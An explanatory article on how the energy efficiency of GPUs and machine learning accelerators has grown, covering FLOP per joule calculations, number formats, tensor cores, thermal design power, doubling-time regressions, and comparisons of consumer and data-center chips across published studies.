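# How fast GPUs and machine learning accelerators have gained FLOP per watt

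## What FLOP per watt measures and how a doubling time is fitted

FLOP per watt measures a chip's energy efficiency, or how much arithmetic it does per unit of electrical energy. Deep learning runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed for drawing images, and purpose-built accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their efficiency has grown roughly exponentially since the late 2000s, so researchers report the growth as a doubling time, the number of years efficiency takes to double.

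Published doubling times range from about 1.4 to 4 years. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) reports a doubling every three to four years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports 3.0 years for chips used in machine learning. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports doubling times as short as 1.39 years. Over ten years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 140 with a 1.4-year doubling time, but less than 6 with a four-year doubling time.

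Much of the gap comes from differences in which chips, number format and power figure each study used. Sun and colleagues included more than 1,900 GPUs of every kind and rated them at a clock speed they can sustain. The 1.39-year figure covers only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. It is based on 16-bit arithmetic on special matrix units and includes the speedup from a shortcut that works only on some data. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found a doubling time outside the usual range, 5.19 years, for 64-bit arithmetic on chips with few units for it.

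### From FLOP/s and watts to FLOP per joule

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A floating-point number is stored with an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it can be very large or very small. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second; datasheets usually write it FLOPS, or TFLOPS for trillions per second. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and chip makers count each multiplication and addition as two operations.

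A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Divide FLOP/s by watts and the seconds cancel:

(FLOP / second) ÷ (joule / second) = FLOP / joule

"FLOP per watt" is short for FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as FLOP per joule. It doesn't measure speed, so a slow chip that draws very little power can score higher than a fast one.

Take NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU announced in 2022, in the server version that NVIDIA labels SXM. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use a rating of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s for its 16-bit arithmetic, and NVIDIA lists its power at up to 700 watts. Then

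989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W = 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

or 1.41 trillion operations per joule. Turned upside down, each operation costs about 0.7 picojoules, a picojoule being a trillionth of a joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) has the same 1.4 trillion for this chip.

Only part of those 0.7 picojoules goes into arithmetic. In a table of rough energy estimates, Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 picojoules for accessing a single bit of the chip's main memory. On these estimates, fetching one 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than a hundred times the H100's total energy per operation. The chip can therefore reach its rated efficiency only if it uses each number many times after fetching it, which is possible when it multiplies large matrices but much harder in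 many other programs.

The rating is also a peak, calculated by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can do per clock cycle and by the clock speed. Epoch AI reports that machine learning training might reach 20 to 70 percent of this peak. Trend studies use the peak because makers publish it for nearly every chip, and nobody has run the same program on every chip released since 2007.

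### Number formats, tensor cores and sparse ratings

The H100's figure of 1.41 trillion applies to one number format. A floating-point format divides its bits into a sign, an exponent, which sets how large or small a number can get, and a fraction, which sets how finely it distinguishes neighboring values. FP32, the long-time standard for graphics, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. FP16 has 5 and 10. Google's BF16 also uses 16 bits but has 8 and 7. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google chose this split because it had concluded that neural networks need range more than precision. NVIDIA's TF32 has 19 bits, despite its name. FP8 comes in two versions, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits and one with 5 and 2. INT8 stores whole numbers, so its operations are strictly OPs, not FLOPs, though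 many comparisons list them together. FP64, the largest of these formats, is used for scientific computing.

Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement. In a simple multiplier, the number of logic gates grows with the square of the number of bits. Actual chips gain less than this implies because much of their circuitry does other things. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the working rule that halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second.

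A larger jump came from the tensor core, a unit dedicated to matrix multiplication. An ordinary arithmetic unit in a GPU handles one multiply-add per clock cycle. Each of NVIDIA's first tensor cores, in the V100 of 2017, handled 64 per cycle, enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third. Google's TPUs use larger matrix units. Each one in the TPU v2 is a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers and adders that performs 32,768 operations per cycle. AMD calls its equivalents matrix cores, and Intel calls its own matrix engines. These units save energy partly because many multipliers share the same control circuitry.

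A chip's FLOP/s rating also depends on whether it assumes sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip half the multiplications in a matrix, and so process it twice as fast, when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. NVIDIA's sparse rating counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, while a dense rating counts only the operations it carries out. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, it gave preliminary FP16 ratings of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s dense and 2,000 trillion sparse. Its current product page lists the sparse rating, 1,979 trillion, and dividing that by 700 watts overstates the chip's efficiency on ordinary data by a factor of two.

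The table works out the H100's efficiency at 700 watts for several formats. The dense tensor-core ratings are half of NVIDIA's sparse ones.

| Format and unit | Dense rating (trillion FLOP/s) | Sparse rating (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense efficiency (trillion FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, ordinary units | 34 | none | 0.05 |
| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | none | 0.10 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 495 | 989 | 0.71 |
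| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 990 | 1,979 | 1.41 |
| FP8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 2.83 |

This chip's rated efficiency for FP8 with sparsity is about 116 times its rated efficiency for FP64 on ordinary units, a gain that would take 14 years at 40 percent growth a year.

### Thermal design power

The 700 watts in the example are the chip's thermal design power, or TDP. Epoch AI describes TDP as the chip designer's requirement for how much heat a cooling system should be able to remove from the chip. Datasheets list TDP but not power draw. TDP can stand in for power draw because all the electrical energy a chip consumes becomes heat.

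A chip's thermal design power (TDP) differs from both its maximum and its average power draw. Del Sozzo and colleagues, citing a computer architecture textbook, put TDP at around two-thirds of maximum draw. Sun and colleagues note that a chip can exceed its TDP for short periods and can stay under it by shutting down parts of its circuits. They still consider it a reasonable estimate of average power for a chip running regular workloads at its base clock, the speed it can keep up indefinitely. Designers build in different safety margins, and some quote TDP for a chip alone while others quote it for a whole card with memory and other circuitry. Epoch AI therefore warns against using TDP for exact comparisons.

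Dividing peak FLOP/s by TDP also combines figures from two different operating states. NVIDIA calculates its peak ratings at the boost clock, a higher speed that, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, would quickly push the chip past its TDP if sustained. For example, besides the 700-watt H100 SXM, NVIDIA sells a version for standard server slots, the H100 NVL, with a dense FP16 rating of about 835 trillion FLOP/s and a TDP of at most 400 watts. That comes to 2.09 trillion FLOP per joule, 48 percent more than the SXM version, from the same chip design. Some of the gain may be real, since chips generally run more efficiently at lower power, but some probably reflects a peak rate that the card could not sustain on 400 watts.

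These errors affect a trend less than they affect the figure for a single chip. If every chip drew 20 percent more power than its TDP, every efficiency figure would be too high by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. The doubling time is wrong only if the ratio of real power to TDP drifts over the years.

### Fitting a doubling time

In 2011, Jonathan Koomey and three co-authors reported that the number of computations a computer could do per kilowatt-hour at full output had doubled about every 1.6 years since the beginning of the computer age, a trend now called Koomey's law. In the magazine *Electronic Design*, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD put the total gain between the mid-1940s and 2000 at more than ten billion times. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey says that a second look at the 2011 data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years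 for the period after 2000. He links the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, under which transistors had needed proportionally less power as they shrank. Supercomputers have since improved at roughly this slower pace. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most efficient systems on the Green500 ranking went from 4.5 billion FLOP per joule in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, which works out to a doubling about every two and a half years.

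To get such a number for GPUs, researchers usually assume that efficiency E grows at a constant rate over time t:

E = a · e^(bt)

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the curve into a straight line:

ln E = ln a + b · t

Each chip is then a point, with its release date on one axis and the logarithm of its efficiency on the other. Ordinary least squares regression picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope b yields both of the figures that studies report:

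annual growth = e^b − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / b

A doubling time of 3.0 years means a slope of 0.693 / 3.0 = 0.231 and growth of 26 percent a year. Growth of 40 percent a year means a slope of ln 1.4 = 0.336 and a doubling time of 2.06 years.

| Doubling time (years) | Slope b | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.495 | 64% | 141-fold |
| 2.06 | 0.336 | 40% | 29-fold |
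| 2.7 | 0.257 | 29% | 13-fold |
| 3.0 | 0.231 | 26% | 10-fold |
| 4.0 | 0.173 | 19% | 5.7-fold |

Published growth rates and doubling times do not always match, so it is worth converting between them by hand. Epoch AI reported in its November 2026 overview that leading chips gain roughly 40 percent a year in efficiency and double approximately every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40 percent a year doubles efficiency in about two years, as Epoch AI's 2024 estimate has it. The 2.7-year figure may be left over from Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for GPUs in general at FP32.

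A fitted slope has a margin of error. Del Sozzo and colleagues derive theirs from the scatter of the points around the line and report 90 percent confidence intervals. Epoch AI used the bootstrap. It drew chips at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, refitted the line, and did this a thousand times to see how much the doubling time varied. Its estimate was 3.0 years, with a range of 2.7 to 3.3. For a given error in the slope, the error in the doubling time grows with the square of the doubling time, so it is larger for slow trends. An error of 0.02 in b shifts a doubling time of 1.4 years by about 0.06 years and one of 4 years by nearly half a year.

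Efficiency is FLOP/s divided by power, so its growth factor is the growth factor of FLOP/s divided by that of power. On a logarithmic scale, the slope for efficiency is the slope for FLOP/s minus the slope for power. In the data of Del Sozzo and colleagues, the FP16 performance of NVIDIA's top data-center GPU grew by 68.7 percent a year and its TDP by 8.6 percent. Dividing 1.687 by 1.086 gives 1.553, or 55.3 percent growth a year, which matches their directly fitted rate of 55.4 percent except for rounding. Subtracting the growth percentages would give 60.1 percent, which is too high.

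### Which chips go into the fit

A shortcut skips the regression and compares only the first chip with the last. Five generations of Google's training supercomputers show what this does. Jouppi and colleagues give their peak performance per watt of TDP relative to the first: 1 in 2017, 1.8 in 2018, 4.9 in 2021, 5.2 in 2023 and 29.3 in 2025. The two endpoints imply a slope of ln 29.3 / 8 = 0.422 and a doubling time of 1.64 years. A regression through all five points has a slope of 0.368 and a doubling time of 1.88 years, because it also takes in the near standstill between 2021 and 2023. Five points are still very few. Leave out 2025 and the fitted doubling time rises to 2.5 years. (The 2025 value also counts 8-bit operations where the 2017 value counts 16-bit ones, so part of the last leap is a change of format.)

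Endpoints can mislead about power in the same way. The TDP of NVIDIA's top data-center GPU rose from 170.9 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, or 10.9 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted a rate of 8.6 percent a year, and the 2025 chip's TDP is well above their fitted line.

An extreme case is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, which covers performance but not power. The 2024 version is based on a rise from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to growth of 138 percent a year, a doubling time of 0.8 years. But the first number is for FP16 and the second is for FP4 with sparsity. By the usual rule, going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for another factor of two. Without that combined factor of eight, growth is about 84 percent a year.

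A regression also requires choosing which chips to include. Fitting every chip gives each product the same weight regardless of how many were sold, and a year with many small, low-power cards affects the fitted line as much as a year with many flagships. Of the 102 GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, 60 have a TDP between 200 and 300 watts, largely because a standard server slot can supply only about 300. TDP across all 102 therefore grew by just 4.6 percent a year. Fitting only the best chip of each year follows the frontier, where makers have been willing to raise power and price for more speed, but it requires a definition of "best". Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the chip with the highest average performance across three formats, among those with a known price, which may not be the chip with the most FLOP per watt.

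In their data, choosing between the yearly best chips and the whole group makes little difference to the FP16 efficiency trend. The best chips gained performance faster (68.7 against 62.3 percent a year), but their power also grew faster, so FLOP per watt rose by about 55 percent a year in both sets. The two effects need not cancel in other datasets.

Whether chips with and without tensor cores share a line matters much more. Epoch AI fits tensor-core and non-tensor-core arithmetic separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the tensor-core rating for every chip that has one, reasoning that both kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip. If efficiency doubled every three years for 18 years, with a single tenfold jump halfway through, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced chips would have a doubling time of 1.64 years, although efficiency never grew that fast before or after the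 jump. A tenfold jump is about the gain in speed that Epoch AI estimated for moving from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores. The line would also overstate the total gain. Six doublings and the jump would make the last chips about 640 times as efficient as the first, which is a doubling every 1.93 years. Forecasting with this line means assuming that there will be more such jumps.

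## Consumer graphics cards and data-center chips

Manufacturers sell GPUs both as graphics cards for personal computers, such as NVIDIA's GeForce line, and as accelerators for servers, such as the A100 and H100. Researchers have trained neural networks on both. Two early studies of GPU efficiency put both kinds into one dataset, so their trends cover the two together.

### A catalog of 4,000 chips

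In 2019, Sun and colleagues investigated whether Dennard scaling still held and whether the number of transistors on a chip was still doubling regularly, as Moore's law predicts. They gathered the specifications of every CPU and GPU they could find that Intel, AMD or NVIDIA had released since January 2000, a total of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. The data included each chip's release date, transistor size, area, base clock and thermal design power (TDP).

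They measure efficiency as a GPU's theoretical FLOP/s at base clock divided by its TDP, excluding tensor cores. The fastest GPUs in their comparison reach 16 trillion FLOP/s, about the V100's FP32 rating, while NVIDIA rates the V100's tensor cores at 125 trillion. They report that efficiency doubles around every three to four years, but give no slope or confidence interval. From this they expected that by 2020 some GPU would deliver more than 10 trillion FLOP/s on less than 200 watts. A GPU had reached this level by April 2021 at the latest, when NVIDIA launched the A30, a server card with 10.3 trillion FLOP/s at 165 watts.

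One analysis found that the most important factor in making GPUs faster was clock frequency, which tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. The largest chips also grew in area, which left room for more arithmetic units. The TDP of flagship cards rose from around 150 watts to around 300. Cards first reached that level between 2010 and 2012, and TDP then rose more slowly because air and water cooling could remove little more heat.

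These factors explain speed much better than they explain efficiency. The power that a chip spends on switching its transistors is roughly

P = C · V² · f

where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits that switch, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Dividing by f gives the energy per clock cycle, C · V², and the clock drops out. A faster clock therefore leaves the switching energy per operation unchanged at best, and increases it if the chip needs a higher voltage to keep up. A larger chip does more operations and uses more power in about the same proportion. A higher TDP only makes the denominator larger.

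The efficiency gain has to come mostly from lower capacitance and voltage, which smaller transistors provide, or from better circuit design. In Sun and colleagues' data, power per transistor fell as transistors shrank, while power per square millimeter mostly stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts. The study's newest chips, with 7-nanometer transistors, drew unusually high power for their size, but there were only eight of them.

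The GeForce GTX 980 of 2014 and GTX 1080 of 2016 show that clock speed and efficiency can rise together. The clock went from 1,216 to 1,733 MHz, part of the biggest jump in the study. (Both figures are boost clocks, although the study says it uses base clocks.) FP32 performance rose by 78 percent and TDP by only 9 percent, so FLOP per watt rose by 63 percent. NVIDIA had moved to much smaller transistors and used part of the power they saved to run the chip faster.

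Clock speeds seem to have risen mainly in the wider GPU market. Epoch AI found no significant change in clock speed among 47 accelerators that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023.

### From FLOP per watt to energy per inference

In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) wanted to estimate the energy of one inference, meaning one run of a trained network on one input, such as a photo to classify. To get efficiency figures, they divided peak FLOP/s by TDP for 31 NVIDIA GPUs released between November 2010 and April 2021, 20 for desktops and 11 for servers. They left out Google's TPUs because Google had published too little about them.

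The FP32 efficiency of desktop cards rose from 6.5 billion FLOP per joule for the GeForce GTX 580 of 2010 to 102 billion for the RTX 3090 of 2020. The server chips had far higher tensor-core ratings, 417 billion for the V100 and 780 billion for the A100. Desislavov and colleagues did not expect real networks to reach these ratings, since tensor cores can't do every operation in a network.

So Desislavov and colleagues scaled the ratings down. NVIDIA publishes the speed of many common networks in FP32 and in mixed precision, which uses FP16 on tensor cores where it can and FP32 elsewhere. On the V100, mixed precision made eight image-network runs 1.62 to 3.28 times as fast, with an average of 2.27. The researchers multiplied the V100's FP32 rating by this average, and made similar estimates for language networks and for two other chips.

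| GPU | Tensor-core rating (billion FLOP per joule) | Adjusted, image networks | Adjusted, language networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 417 | 119 | 138 |
| T4 | 929 | 312 | 365 |
| A100 | 780 | 131 | 183 |

The A100 is rated 87 percent more efficient than the V100, but the adjustment reduces that gain to 10 percent on images and 33 percent on language.

The adjusted figures are still estimates. They assume that a network running in FP32 reaches the chip's full FP32 peak, which is too generous, and that the chip draws exactly its TDP. On the other hand, some of the runs were poor tests of a large chip. Those with BERT, a language network, processed only eight inputs at a time, which tends to leave tensor cores idle. The A100's language average is rough because it comes from four runs with speedups between 2.55 and 7.77, but it shows that networks of that time gained much less from tensor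 cores than the chips' rated speeds implied.

Desislavov and colleagues drew trend lines through their adjusted data but gave no doubling times. In an ordinary least squares fit through all 32 entries in their table for image networks, FLOP per watt doubles every 2.6 years. A fit for language networks gives 2.5 years. Both doubling times are shorter than Sun and colleagues' range, partly because the later entries include tensor cores.

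The step from efficiency to energy is a division:

energy per inference (joules) = FLOP per inference ÷ FLOP per joule

For the denominator, they used their trend line's value at each network's release date. Individual chips from their table give similar results. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, needs 1.42 billion FLOP per image, which takes 0.09 joules on a GeForce GTX 680 from the same year. The most accurate classifier of early 2021 in their data needs about 1,040 billion FLOP, or 7.9 joules on an A100 at its adjusted efficiency. That is 730 times AlexNet's arithmetic but about 90 times its energy. EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, needs no more arithmetic than AlexNet but classifies 79 percent of test images correctly, up from AlexNet's 57 percent. On a V100, it would use about an eighth of the energy AlexNet takes on the GTX 680.

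The paper's main finding is that energy per inference rose exponentially for the most accurate networks of each year, but hardly at all across networks in general. The joule figures are probably too low, since they assume a fully used chip and leave out the energy used by the rest of the computer.

The first study ends in 2019 and the second in 2021, before the H100 was released. Neither compares consumer and data-center chips of the same generation.

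### Five pairs of chips

Such a comparison must also account for the accumulation format of the tensor cores. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products, and the accumulation format is the format, FP16 or FP32, in which the chip keeps the running total. Training normally uses FP32 totals because they prevent rounding errors from building up. GeForce cards run at half speed with FP32 accumulation, while data-center chips such as the A100 run at full speed with either format.

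The table shows peak ratings divided by power limits, in billions of FLOP per joule. The figures for the three newest GeForce cards come from NVIDIA's description of its RTX 50 series, those for the RTX 2080 Ti from its description of the RTX 40 series, and those for the A100 from its datasheet. The figures for the GTX 1080 Ti, P100 and V100 come from Desislavov and colleagues. The B200 figures use the ratings of the version for eight-GPU servers, which are about 75 trillion FLOP/s in FP32, 2,250 trillion in dense FP16 and 1,000 watts.

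| Chip | Power limit (watts) | FP32, ordinary units | Dense FP16 on tensor cores, FP32 accumulation | Dense FP16 on tensor cores, FP16 accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti (consumer, 2017) | 250 | 45 | no tensor cores | no tensor cores |
| P100 (data center, 2016) | 300 | 35 | no tensor cores | no tensor cores |
| RTX 2080 Ti (consumer, 2018) | 260 | 55 | 219 | 438 |
| V100 (data center, 2017) | 300 | 52 | 417 | 417 |
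| RTX 3090 (consumer, 2020) | 350 | 102 | 203 | 407 |
| A100 SXM (data center, 2020) | 400 | 49 | 780 | 780 |
| RTX 4090 (consumer, 2022) | 450 | 184 | 367 | 734 |
| H100 SXM (data center, 2022) | 700 | 96 | 1,413 | 1,413 |
| RTX 5090 (consumer, 2025) | 575 | 182 | 364 | 729 |
| B200 (data center, 2024) | 1,000 | 75 | 2,250 | 2,250 |

In FP32, the consumer card delivers more FLOP per watt in every pair. Its lead is 28 percent in the first pair, 4 percent in the second, and roughly twofold or more in the later ones. On tensor cores with FP32 accumulation, the consumer card always trails, by a factor of 1.9 against the V100, 3.8 against the A100 and the H100, and 6.2 against the B200. With FP16 accumulation, the RTX 2080 Ti is slightly ahead of the V100, but the later consumer cards trail by factors of two to three.

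The RTX 3090's FP32 lead over the A100 is partly an artifact of dividing by TDP. NVIDIA sets a data-center chip's power limit high enough for its tensor cores, and a program that uses only the ordinary units may well draw less. But the RTX 3090 is also well ahead of the 250-watt A100 for standard server slots, which has the same FP32 rating as the 400-watt version and so reaches 78 billion FLOP per joule.

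Neither GPU in the first pair has tensor cores, but the two differ widely in FP16. The P100 runs FP16 at twice its FP32 speed, or 71 billion FLOP per joule. The GTX 1080 Ti runs it at 1/64 of its FP32 speed, because NVIDIA gave the card very few FP16 units. Such low ratings look like data-entry errors. Epoch AI found 20 GPUs with FP16 ratings about 60 times lower than their FP32 ratings in an earlier dataset, which it had built for a study of GPU prices, partly from the data of Sun and colleagues. It dropped those FP16 ratings as possibly erroneous, though some may have been correct.

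### Clocks and power limits

Consumer cards run close to the highest speed their cooling allows, and the last few percent of speed take disproportionately more power. The RTX 3090 and RTX 3090 Ti use the same chip design, but the Ti has 2 percent more arithmetic units, a 10 percent higher boost clock and a 29 percent higher power limit, at 450 watts. It therefore does 13 percent less FP32 arithmetic per joule. The increase in power is close to what the formula for switching power predicts. If voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock, power grows with the cube of the clock, and the Ti would need 35 percent more power.

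NVIDIA also sells its consumer designs as server cards with a limit of 300 watts. The A40 has the same design and number of units as the RTX 3090 Ti. Its FP32 rating is 6 or 7 percent lower, but it uses a third less power, which makes it 40 percent more efficient. The L40 shares its design with the RTX 4090 and reaches 302 billion FLOP per joule in FP32, compared with 184 billion for the consumer card and 96 billion for the H100. Consumer cards are therefore more efficient in FP32 than chips NVIDIA designs for large-scale computing, like the A100 and H100, but not more efficient than server cards with a consumer design.

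Some of this advantage exists only in the rated specifications, not in actual use. The L40's FP32 rating implies a clock of about 2.49 GHz, almost the same as the RTX 4090's 2.52 GHz. But the L40 has 11 percent more active units and two-thirds of the power, so it is unlikely to hold that clock under a heavy load. The L4, a 72-watt server card, is a more extreme case. It uses the same chip design as a 285-watt NVIDIA gaming card, yet its tensor-core rating works out to 1,680 billion FLOP per joule, more than the H100's.

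The difference between base and boost clocks matters less. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists a base clock of 2.01 GHz and a boost clock of 2.41 GHz, so a rating based on the base clock, as in Sun and colleagues, would be 17 percent lower than the one in the table. A consistent gap like this, like a consistent error in TDP, shifts every card's FLOP per watt by the same proportion and does not change the doubling time.

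### Product segmentation

Companies often sell one design as several products with different features switched on, so that buyers who need a feature pay more for it. Half-speed FP32 accumulation on GeForce cards appears to be an example. The RTX 2080 Ti shares a chip design with the Titan RTX, a more expensive card from 2018. Desislavov and colleagues list the Titan RTX at 130.5 trillion FLOP/s in mixed precision at 280 watts and the RTX 2080 Ti at 56.9 trillion at 250 watts, which makes the Titan about twice as efficient.

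Comparing the A40 with the RTX 3090 Ti makes it easier to separate the causes. With FP32 accumulation, the A40 does 2.8 times as much tensor arithmetic per joule. Its lower clock and power limit account for a factor of 1.4, as they do in non-tensor FP32 arithmetic, and the RTX 3090 Ti's limit on FP32 accumulation accounts for the remaining factor of two.

This limit lowers the efficiency of GeForce cards but doesn't change how fast it grows, because it has been exactly a factor of two on every flagship from the RTX 2080 Ti to the RTX 5090. Growth depends on how much of each chip NVIDIA gives to tensor cores. A GPU consists of many identical blocks, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Dividing a GPU's tensor-core rating by its number of blocks and its clock speed gives the work per block per cycle. With FP16 accumulation, this is 1,024 FLOP for the RTX 2080 Ti, 3090, 4090 and 5090,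 so the whole gain in consumer tensor-core speed over those seven years came from more blocks and faster clocks. The data-center line also started at 1,024 with the V100, but NVIDIA doubled that to 2,048 in the A100 and doubled it again to 4,096 in the H100.

Consumer cards have the advantage in ordinary FP32. Their lead jumped with the RTX 3090 because NVIDIA gave it twice as many FP32 units per block as the RTX 2080 Ti. The A100 did not get this change, but it has FP64 units that run at half its FP32 speed. The RTX 5090 runs FP64 at 1/64 of its FP32 speed and includes FP64 units only so that programs that need the format will work. In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that the typical ratio was 1/2 for scientific GPUs and 1/32 for gaming GPUs.

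### Memory

GeForce cards use GDDR memory, separate chips placed around the processor on the circuit board. The large data-center chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. The shorter wires carry each bit with less energy. Peak FLOP/s does not depend on memory, so the memory type affects FLOP per watt only through the power limit.

Memory uses a modest share of the power. At 5 picojoules per bit, a rough estimate from Ho and colleagues, the RTX 3090's memory would use 37 watts at its full speed of 936 gigabytes per second, about a tenth of the card's limit. At the same energy per bit, the fastest A100's memory would use 82 of the card's 400 watts to move 2,039 gigabytes per second, though its HBM probably needs less. These amounts are too small to explain gaps of two- to sixfold in either direction.

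When a language model writes text for one user, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every word or part of a word. Memory speed therefore usually limits how fast the text is produced, and differences in tensor-core ratings matter much less. The A100 can move 5.1 gigabytes per second for every watt of its power limit, compared with 2.7 for the RTX 3090. Hazy Research's *Intelligence Per Watt* (2025) compared the same language model on two chips and found that a B200 did 1.5 times as well per watt as an Apple M4 Max laptop chip. A laptop chip is not a graphics card, but that gap is far smaller than the sixfold difference between the ratings of the RTX 5090 and the B200.

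### Different levels, different growth rates

The pairs also give growth rates, though these are rough because each is calculated from only two endpoints. Consumer FP32 efficiency quadrupled between the GTX 1080 Ti and the RTX 5090, doubling about every 3.9 years. Data-center FP32 efficiency only slightly more than doubled from the P100 to the B200, over about eight years, and the B200 is less efficient in FP32 than the H100.

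On tensor cores with FP32 accumulation, data-center chips doubled their efficiency about every 2.8 years from the V100 to the B200. Consumer cards gained 67 percent between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5090, a rate of one doubling every 8.6 years. Nearly all of that gain came with the RTX 4090, when NVIDIA moved from Samsung's 8-nanometer manufacturing process to a more advanced one at TSMC. The RTX 5090 uses a process of the same class. Its rated throughput is 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090's and its power limit is 28 percent higher, so its efficiency did not improve.

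Consumer cards also improved faster than server cards in FP32 in the older data from Desislavov and colleagues. Least squares fits show FLOP per watt doubling every 2.9 years for their 20 desktop cards and every 4.2 years for their 11 server cards, a small sample. Without the T4, a 70-watt card with far higher FLOP per watt than the rest, the server figure is 5.0 years.

Epoch AI estimates that FP32 FLOP per watt doubles every 2.7 years for GPUs in general and every 3.0 years for those used in machine learning, a difference in the same direction but much smaller. It also found the machine learning chips more efficient on average, which seems to contradict the pairs. This is probably because the pairs contain only flagships, while Epoch's general dataset includes hundreds of cheap and mid-range cards, and its machine learning dataset includes both GeForce cards and server cards like the L40.

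A dataset that switches from one class of chip and number format to another can show a trend that neither class has. Researchers commonly used GeForce cards and FP32 in the early 2010s, and data-center chips with tensor cores by 2020. FLOP per watt rose 120-fold from the GTX 580's FP32 rating to the A100's tensor-core rating nine and a half years later, a doubling every 1.4 years. It rose 7.5-fold between the same two chips when both are rated in FP32, a doubling every 3.2 years.

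## Chips used for machine learning: Epoch AI's estimates of 2023 and 2024

The chips researchers use to train neural networks are a small part of the market, and they may improve faster or slower than the rest. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos compared the two groups using two datasets. The first, which they assembled themselves, covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in notable machine learning experiments. The second builds on the catalog of Sun and colleagues and covers 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of them rarely used for training.

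For both groups, Epoch AI divided peak FP32 performance, without tensor cores, by thermal design power (TDP). It considers TDP a reasonably good approximation of power use because chips in data centers run almost nonstop. The growth rates in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's doubling times.

| | Machine learning chips | General GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of FP32 FLOP/s | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
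| Doubling time of FP32 FLOP per watt | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| Growth in FLOP per watt | 26% a year | 29% a year |
| Implied growth in power | about 7% a year | about 5% a year |

The efficiency fit for machine learning chips uses 43 data points, which matches the number of chips for which Epoch AI had a TDP. The four missing chips are probably TPUs, since Epoch AI says that most of its data on secondary specifications leave TPUs out. The bootstrap range for the doubling time of machine learning chips, 2.7 to 3.3 years, just reaches the 2.7 years for general GPUs, and the two datasets cover different years. The study therefore gives no sign that machine learning chips improved faster than general GPUs, and only weak evidence that they improved more slowly. The figure for general GPUs is close to the 2.6 years that Koomey found for computers after 2000.

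### More efficient, but no faster to improve

Epoch AI found that the machine learning chips were more efficient on average. It suggests this is because most of them run in data centers, where operators care about energy use. Researchers also tend to choose the most powerful hardware they can get, so their chips rank near the top of the market in most respects.

Choosing efficient chips raises the trend line without making it steeper, as long as their lead over the average chip stays the same. The chosen chips and chips in general also depend on the same advances in manufacturing, which account for much of the improvement in efficiency.

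The small difference in the growth rates comes from power. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years in both groups, so efficiency could grow more slowly in one group only if its power grew faster. NVIDIA raised the TDP of its main training chip from 400 watts for the A100 to 700 for the H100, while a card for a personal computer has to work with an ordinary power supply and fan. But the implied growth in power is only a rough estimate, and Epoch AI saw no clear trend when it plotted TDP directly.

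In the study's fits, the number of transistors on a machine learning chip doubled every 2.9 years. Combined with the rates in the table, this means that FP32 speed per transistor rose by about 6 percent a year, while the number of transistors that one watt could run rose by about 18 percent. These rates suggest that, on a logarithmic scale, lower power per transistor accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain in FP32 efficiency, and higher speed per transistor accounts for the rest.

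### What an FP32 trend leaves out

FP32 is convenient for measuring a long trend because 45 of the 47 chips have a rating for it. But chip makers have devoted a growing share of each machine learning chip to tensor cores, which the FP32 rating excludes. By that rating, the most efficient chip in the study is NVIDIA's L40, although the H100's tensor cores do nearly five times as much FP16 arithmetic per joule.

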